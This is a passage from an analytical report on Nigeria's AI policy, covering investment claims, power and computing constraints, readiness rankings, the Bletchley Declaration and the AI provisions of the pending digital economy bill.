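Counting all of this as investment in AI is also generous. Schindler and colleagues report that existing data centres in sub-Saharan Africa mainly serve telecommunications and general cloud computing, although owners can add specialised chips later. The strategy is unlikely to explain much of the spending, since MTN had finished its first phase by July 2025, two months before the ministry published the final text.

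NCAIR lists public money separately. The government announced ₦12 billion for six research clusters, which would involve up to 36 professors and more than 200 researchers. More than ₦30 billion in public investment supports UniPods, university centres that help turn research into products. Together, these sums are worth about $29 million, less than 2% of the $1.85 billion. The comparison leaves out the government's spending on 3MTT and the much larger $2 billion fibre-optic network. The planned 90,000-kilometre network would help AI users, but it would serve every other internet user too.

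In August 2026 Akume said that a new cloud policy aimed to attract $750 million in private investment over 24 months. This is a target, so it cannot be added to the commitments.

### Electricity and computing power

Nigeria has 25 data centres, behind South Africa with 62 and ahead of Kenya with 19. Esene treats this as a strength and credits the country with "gains in power reforms". But Schindler and colleagues report that 86% of Nigerian firms own or share a generator, compared with 65% in Kenya and 63% in South Africa. Generators usually cost more to run than a reliable grid. Even a short power cut can interrupt the training of an AI model, and for a small business the first problem may be keeping its computers on.

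Access to computing is another weakness. Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the powerful computers they need for research, according to UNDP figures that Schindler and colleagues cite. A specialist in a rich country can test a change to a model every 30 minutes, while an African counterpart may wait up to six days. The gap encourages skilled people to leave, so 3MTT might train people for jobs in London or Toronto unless they can do advanced work at home.

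Tijani said in November 2026 that the government was setting up shared computing capacity for researchers, more than two years after the August 2024 draft proposed centres to provide it. Private projects may help sooner. Cassava Technologies and the chipmaker Nvidia have a $700 million deal to install 12,000 AI chips in five African countries, including Nigeria.

### The IMF paper and the readiness rankings

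Esene reported that Tijani said the IMF paper "strongly validates" his ministry's plans. Whitehead's *Tijani Welcomes IMF's Naming of Nigeria as a Leading African AI Economy* (2026) described the paper as a recognition of the country, while allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Opportunity Hinges On Power, Broadband, Skills* (2026) emphasised its warnings. Both readings have some basis, but the paper presents its authors' views, not necessarily those of the IMF.

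Schindler and colleagues estimate how much AI could raise productivity over ten years. For each sector of the economy, they multiply four numbers and then add up the results:

*size of the sector × share of tasks AI can affect × share of firms or workers using AI × saving on each task*

Because the numbers are multiplied, one low value keeps the gain small. With today's low adoption, AI is estimated to raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% after a decade, compared with about 1% in Europe. Nigeria has the third-highest estimate in the region, behind South Africa and Mauritius. Its mix of jobs is closer to that of middle-income countries, with more work that AI can affect.

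A country with high estimated potential gains may not be ready to achieve them. The paper names Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, the Seychelles and South Africa, but not Nigeria, as better-prepared economies in the region.

In the paper's favourable scenario, with faster adoption and large gains in farming, AI makes the region's economy about 4% larger after ten years. This is below the 5% to which Kashifu's lowest estimate for Nigeria came in 2020, though some countries could do better than the regional average. The method is deliberately cautious and leaves out, for example, new inventions that AI might make possible. AI is also improving quickly, so the gain could be larger than 4%.

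Nigeria rose in the Oxford Insights readiness index from 103rd in 2023 to 72nd of 195 countries in 2025. NCAIR attributes the rise to progress in governance, policy direction and institutions.

Such an index combines measures of the conditions for using AI. The IMF's index, for instance, averages scores for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and laws. A government can improve such conditions by writing policies and creating institutions, long before hospitals or farms use more AI. A country's rank also depends on how other countries perform and on any changes in method between editions. Nigeria's rise of 31 places is therefore a good sign for its policy work, but weak evidence that AI has improved public services or the economy.

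Nigeria also overtook Egypt and Kenya to become the highest-ranked African country in a 2026 index of responsible AI, according to *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* (Eleanya, 2026). It ranked 38th of 135 countries.

NCAIR's other first place, for optimism about AI, is less informative. It comes from a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos, in which 88% of Nigerian adults reported using chatbots. Only 38% of people in Africa used the internet in 2024, so the survey probably covered people who were already online. Their optimism may help adoption, but it isn't evidence that the government's programmes are working.

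### Is a minister enough?

The technology lawyer Timi Olagunju thinks these programmes need stronger political backing. In TechCabal's *Why Nigeria’s AI future depends on politics, not just policy*, he praises Tijani's advocacy but calls the current efforts "piecemeal" and says AI "cannot be driven by one ministry or an enthusiastic minister". He wants the president to make it a national priority and points to the United States, where the office for science and technology policy is part of the White House. He argues that tax reform and the energy transition both gained momentum in Nigeria once they moved closer to the president.

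TechCabal reports that Tijani obtained presidential approval to treat AI as a national economic priority through the National AI Trust and a connectivity project. Olagunju distinguishes approval for a minister's projects from a mandate that other ministries must follow.

Tijani puts more weight on business, which he expects to build on the foundations that government lays. When he inaugurated the Scaling Hub in June, he used financial technology as his model. He said it had succeeded in Nigeria because of "coordinated investments" by government, regulators, banks, universities and development partners, not just because of brilliant founders.

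The data centres partly support Tijani's argument, since private companies are investing before the foundations are complete. But his example also supports Olagunju's view, because coordination on that scale is hard for one ministry to organise. Electricity is the clearest case, since Tijani can promote fibre and training but does not run the power sector. Schools, hospitals and farms, the Scaling Hub's first users, are also mainly the responsibility of others. Kashifu came close to Olagunju's view in August 2026, when he said Nigeria needed political will, institutions and suitable laws to control its own AI technology.

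Private investment may also depend more on public support than Tijani's division of labour suggests. In the African infrastructure sectors that attracted the most private participation, about half of all projects relied on public support such as joint funding or guarantees. Schindler and colleagues expect the same of AI. A presidential mandate could make it easier to get AI into the budgets of several ministries, though it would not provide that support by itself.

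Olagunju and Tijani also differ on where Nigeria should compete. Olagunju would leave chips and data centres to countries with more energy and capital, and concentrate on skilled workers, data labelling and practical uses of AI. Tijani wants computing capacity in Nigeria as well. Olagunju's plan is cheaper and suits a country with unreliable electricity, but the long waits for computing show that skilled workers also need access to powerful machines, even if those machines are abroad.

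His strongest argument may be about continuity. He proposes a national council for innovation and technology that would outlast any one government, because otherwise "every new administration restarts from scratch". Tijani, for example, started afresh in 2023.

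## AI risk and regulation, from Bletchley to the digital economy bill

Nigeria has endorsed international statements on AI risk since November 2023, but it still has no law specifically for AI. The main attempt at one is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill (the digital economy bill), which would make NITDA the regulator. Lawmakers have been promising since November 2025 that it will pass soon.

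### The Bletchley Declaration

Tijani had been minister for less than three months when he attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on behalf of 28 countries and the European Union. Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African countries among them.

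The declaration covers AI in general but focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. People might misuse such models, or the models might act in ways their developers did not intend and could not control. The countries were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible.

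The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed to study shared risks and build national policies to address them. Those policies could include tests for dangerous abilities, more openness from developers and more expertise within government. The declaration has no deadlines, budgets or penalties, and it lets each country choose an approach that suits its own circumstances and laws, so a government could do very little and still comply.

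Tijani's own statement stressed access to knowledge and taking part in creating value. The declaration also supports helping developing countries build AI capacity, but it is mostly about what powerful systems might do, while Tijani was more concerned that Nigeria might be left out. He made a similar point in London in June 2026, saying that "we need participation beyond the US and the West", according to Warwick Business School.

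His priority makes sense for a country that doesn't build frontier models. But models built abroad can still harm Nigeria, for example if a criminal uses one to attack a Nigerian bank. The country therefore has a direct interest in how well foreign companies test their models.

Nigeria was not part of the summit's main discussion of that subject, a second-day meeting on safety testing between ten AI companies and the leaders of ten countries and the EU. The list of participants in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) includes no African country.

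### International work after Bletchley

Nigeria also joined the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the statement on inclusive AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, neither of which is binding.

Nigeria's clearest practical contribution has been to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Olubunmi Ajala, Tijani's technical adviser, represented the country on the panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Tijani also sits on the AI for Good commission of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

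These positions give Nigeria a voice but not the means to test AI systems. Kenya went further in November 2024 by becoming a founding member of an international network of government AI safety institutes, which Nigeria did not join. The August 2024 draft of Nigeria's strategy scored "existential risks" but proposed no specific response to them. The digital economy bill is therefore better evidence of how the government would handle risk in practice.

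### Kashifu on regulation and trust

Kashifu said the bill was designed to regulate AI before its use became widespread, according to TV360 Nigeria's *Nigeria Government Moves to Regulate Artificial Intelligence With New Bill*. It is already too late to do that for some uses. Nigerian banks and financial technology companies use AI to detect fraud and score borrowers, according to Godwin Agaba Ochube's allAfrica opinion piece *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026).

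Kashifu, speaking on Tijani's behalf at a workshop in Abuja, said Nigeria had moved beyond designing policy and was now working on guidelines and regulatory frameworks, Techeconomy reported. NITDA's draft code of practice for AI is part of this work. A code is quicker to write than an act of parliament and easier to revise as the technology changes. But NITDA would need the bill, or a similar law, to enforce the code with the fines and suspensions described below.

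His other main theme is local technology. In a message a colleague delivered for him in November 2026, he called for indigenous technology, deliberate investment and responsible innovation to build public trust in AI (Alimi, 2026, *NITDA calls for local technology development to strengthen AI trust*). In 2020, Pantami had made a similar case for Nigerian ownership, though mainly on economic grounds.

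Building AI systems in Nigeria could make them easier to trust. Nigerian developers are more likely to notice that a system fails in Hausa or misjudges traders who have no bank records, and a Nigerian regulator can reach them more easily than a company in California. But a lending model built in Lagos can discriminate as badly as one built abroad, so local systems need the same tests as foreign ones.

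### What the digital economy bill would do

The November 2025 version of the Nigerian National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* devotes 15 of its 84 sections to AI. Most of the others deal with electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services.

The AI rules would apply to any person, company or public body that develops, sells or operates AI systems for use in Nigeria, including those based abroad. The bill confusingly calls them "artificial intelligence agents", a term that usually means software that carries out tasks by itself. Those covered would have to manage risks, guard against discrimination, keep records for auditors and tell people about a system's limits. If a system could seriously affect someone's rights, they would also have to allow for human intervention. These duties would depend on the system's risk and the organisation's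 means, so a small start-up would have less to do than a large bank.

A separate, stricter set of principles would require anyone who develops, deploys or uses an AI system to ensure that it is fair, safe and explainable. Taken literally, this would make a shopkeeper who uses a foreign chatbot responsible for explaining how it works, which even its developers can do only in part. NITDA could change the principles by regulation, and it should limit this one to people with some control over the system.

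#### Risk classes

The November 2025 text of the bill contains no risk classes, although press accounts describe it as a risk-based law. NITDA "may" create them later, with the minister's approval. It would consider eight factors, including how severe the damage could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the system operates and whether it affects vulnerable groups. This is close to the Bletchley Declaration's suggestion that countries classify risks according to their own circumstances.

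Leaving the classes to NITDA makes them easier to update, but companies would not know their full duties when the law took effect. The word "may" would also allow NITDA never to create the classes.

This part of the bill may have changed. In July 2026 the bill's sponsor, Senator Shuaib Salisu, said it sorted AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements, according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). He described a 78-page document, while the November text has 58 numbered pages. Lawmakers may have added the classes in between, or Salisu may have been describing how he expected NITDA to use its powers.

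None of the eight factors specifically concerns frontier models. NITDA would have to monitor AI risks across the country and follow new developments in the technology, and this work could cover the dangers discussed at Bletchley. Still, the bill mainly addresses harm to individuals, such as being unfairly refused a loan. Nigeria is sensible to start there, since it can investigate a lender much more easily than test a frontier model.

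#### Impact assessments and audits

An impact assessment sets out whom a system could harm and what its operator will do about it. Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria to pass AI law* reported that developers would have to provide one every year, and WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) reported this requirement for high-stakes uses such as finance and surveillance.

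The November text is less demanding. It requires only one yearly report on AI, from the minister, on how well organisations comply and how AI affects different sectors. Organisations would need impact assessments in proportion to the risk. NITDA could order an assessment or audit in a particular case, or require yearly assessments by regulation. It would also accredit independent auditors, which matters because few public agencies can afford enough specialists to inspect complex AI systems themselves.

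#### Fines and other penalties

The maximum fine would be ₦10 million (about $7,300) or 2% of the organisation's Nigerian revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher. The 2% is higher when revenue exceeds ₦500 million, so a company that earned ₦100 billion in Nigeria could be fined up to ₦2 billion (about $1.5 million).

The penalties are weakest against a foreign company with many Nigerian users but little Nigerian revenue, such as the provider of a free chatbot. Its maximum fine could be ₦10 million, a negligible sum for a large technology company.

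Other penalties could have more effect. NITDA could suspend activities that pose "imminent or serious risks", order compensation for people harmed and make a company account for the profits of a violation. Courts could also award damages for harm caused by an AI system. The clause on damages does not mention fault, so judges would have to decide whether a company that took all reasonable care is still liable.

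#### Supervised testing

The bill would also give a legal basis to the regulatory sandboxes that Pantami favoured in 2020. NITDA could relax some rules for a fixed period, but basic duties on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security would still apply. Participants would report problems and complaints, and NITDA could stop a test that put people at risk.

Priority would go to Nigerian start-ups, companies with substantial local ownership, and products for farming, health or neglected communities. A company that completed its test could use the results as evidence that it met the rules, which is a useful incentive to take part. However, a trial with a few hundred people may miss problems that appear only among millions of users.

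### NITDA as both promoter and regulator

WeeTracker called NITDA a future "super-regulator". The bill would have the agency punish companies for breaking the rules and also help them "get new technologies to market". An agency that has promoted a product may be slow to admit it is harmful.

There are good arguments for using NITDA. It already regulates information technology and oversees NCAIR. Nigeria is short of AI specialists, and a second agency would compete with it for them. Adaramola also points out that sandboxes would show regulators new risks early, and it helps if the people who see those risks can also write the rules.

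But the bill does little to keep NITDA independent. The agency would have to follow any general policy directives from the minister and get the minister's approval for its risk classes. The minister would also publish the yearly report on whether the system was working. NITDA "may" publish draft regulations for public comment, but it wouldn't have to.

The problem is most serious for the government's own AI. The bill covers public bodies, so NITDA might have to investigate a ministry chatbot, an NCAIR project or N-ATLAS, the language model that its parent ministry announced. It would then be judging the work of its own staff or of the minister whose directives it follows. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission could act as a partial check where personal data is involved.

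The National AI Strategy proposed an independent regulator instead. Tijani's ministry published the final strategy in September 2025. Two months later, the digital economy bill, which the ministry had first proposed in 2024, gave the job to NITDA. The two plans are hard to reconcile, though the ministry may have decided that a new regulator would cost too much or take too long.

One agency can probably manage both roles for ordinary commercial products, particularly if it keeps its enforcement staff separate and publishes its decisions. It should not be the only judge of government systems. A short amendment could give those cases to an outside body without the cost of a new regulator.

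### Rival bills

Lawmakers have also proposed separate AI regulators. Adaramola lists two bills from 2023, one on AI and robotics sciences and one to control the use of AI, and a 2024 bill for a National Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority. In December 2024, parliament combined the AI bills introduced between 2021 and 2024. A 2025 bill would create a National AI Commission. If that bill and the digital economy bill both became law, Nigeria would have two bodies overseeing AI, and parliament would need to divide the work between them.

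The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill of 2025 would make foreign digital companies store and process Nigerian users' data in Nigeria and get NITDA's approval before sending it abroad. Foreign companies that train AI models on Nigerian data would pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue each year into an AI development fund. The payment would match the largest revenue-based fine in the digital economy bill, but companies would owe it even if they had broken no rule.

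The case for the bill is that companies profit from Nigerian data while the country gets little in return. The main objection is that the cost of building a data centre in Nigeria might lead a foreign company to limit its services there instead, which would hurt the local businesses that rely on them. Adaramola also notes a conflict with the Data Protection Act, which allows transfers abroad without a regulator's prior approval if certain safeguards are in place.

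In September 2026 Kashifu also said that Nigeria wanted to use a national cloud strategy to turn its data-sovereignty requirements into opportunities for private capital, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026). Rules that keep data in the country would create customers for Nigerian data centres, but they would not necessarily make the data safer, because that depends more on how well the centres protect it.

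### The bill's slow progress

A bill normally needs three readings in both the Senate and the House of Representatives before it goes to the president for assent (his signature). The Senate passed the digital economy bill at second reading on 8 July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). Radio Nigeria Kaduna's *Senate passes 4 bills to second reading* (2025) described it the same day as a bill about digital transactions and services, which is fair for most of it.

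Committees of both chambers held a joint public hearing on 10 November 2025, as Media Rights Agenda reported in *NASS Holds Public Hearing on National Digital Economy, e-Governance Bill 2025*. Their chairmen expected to finish within days, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* (2025) and the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025). Later forecasts were no more accurate:

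| Date of forecast | What was expected |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Passage and assent that week |
| January 2026 | Enactment by March |
| June 2026 | Ready for assent in "weeks or months" |
| July 2026 | Passage in "the next few weeks" |

Salisu made the June forecast and said the bill was at its third reading, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Senate to pass digital economy bill for e-governance, amend cybercrime act*. The National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure* (2026) described the bill as "nearing passage". At an AI summit in Lagos in July, Salisu said lawmakers had amended the bill again in 2026 to match the United Nations convention on cybercrime, ThisDay reported.

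Some of the delay has little to do with AI. Putting the AI rules in a larger bill gave them a better chance of getting through parliament than the separate AI bills had, but they must also wait while other parts of the bill are disputed and changed.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that parliament had passed the bill or that President Bola Tinubu had signed it. The National Assembly's official tracker was out of date in May 2026, when it still listed every stage as "Not Available", including the second reading that the Senate had completed ten months earlier. If the bill is unfinished when the present assembly's term ends in June 2027, it could have to start again.

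Until the digital economy bill passes, Nigeria has to rely on older laws such as the Data Protection Act, which lets people contest decisions made entirely by automated systems. Ochube therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that the act "governs what happens to data, not what complex AI systems do with it". But the act gives much less protection when an official or bank clerk makes the final decision based on an AI system's recommendation, or when the harm does not involve personal data.

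### The National AI Trust

In June 2026 Tijani presented another institution, the National AI Trust, at Warwick Business School's London site. The school hosted a two-day meeting on how to design the trust, one of three that Nigeria planned and the only one abroad. Participants included officials, academics, UNESCO, Microsoft and Goldman Sachs.

The Trust is meant to guide AI adoption, investment and responsible innovation. Tijani called it "one of its kind" and said it would help Nigeria lead Africa. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*, likewise reported that Nigeria had launched a vision for the Trust, not a working body.

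In its April 2026 review, NCAIR had already described the Trust as established. Tijani had obtained presidential approval for the idea, and NCAIR may have treated that approval as the Trust's creation. But the Trust's founders are still discussing its basic design, so it is better described as planned.

Much about the Trust is undecided. Warwick Business School's account gives no budget, legal basis or method of choosing its leaders, and leaves unclear whether the Trust would have power over companies or only give advice. The Trust would need an act of parliament to fine or suspend anyone, and the digital economy bill gives those powers to NITDA. If it only gave advice, it would overlap with the ethics group in the National AI Strategy.

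Tijani wants the Trust to be separate from the government and to outlast the present administration. He said it would survive if it could "demonstrate impact and show its value". That would help, but a new minister can still neglect a successful body that has no legal protection or income of its own.

The Trust would need to be independent of funders and technology companies as well as the government. The London meeting's partners were the MacArthur Foundation, a US charity, and CcHUB, which Tijani co-founded. Microsoft, which attended, sells AI services and could gain from the Trust's advice. Such organisations have useful knowledge and money, but the Trust would need rules on donations and conflicts of interest before it could credibly advise on their products. One of the Warwick academics spoke at the meeting about how the Trust could stay independent, so the organisers were at least aware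 of the problem.
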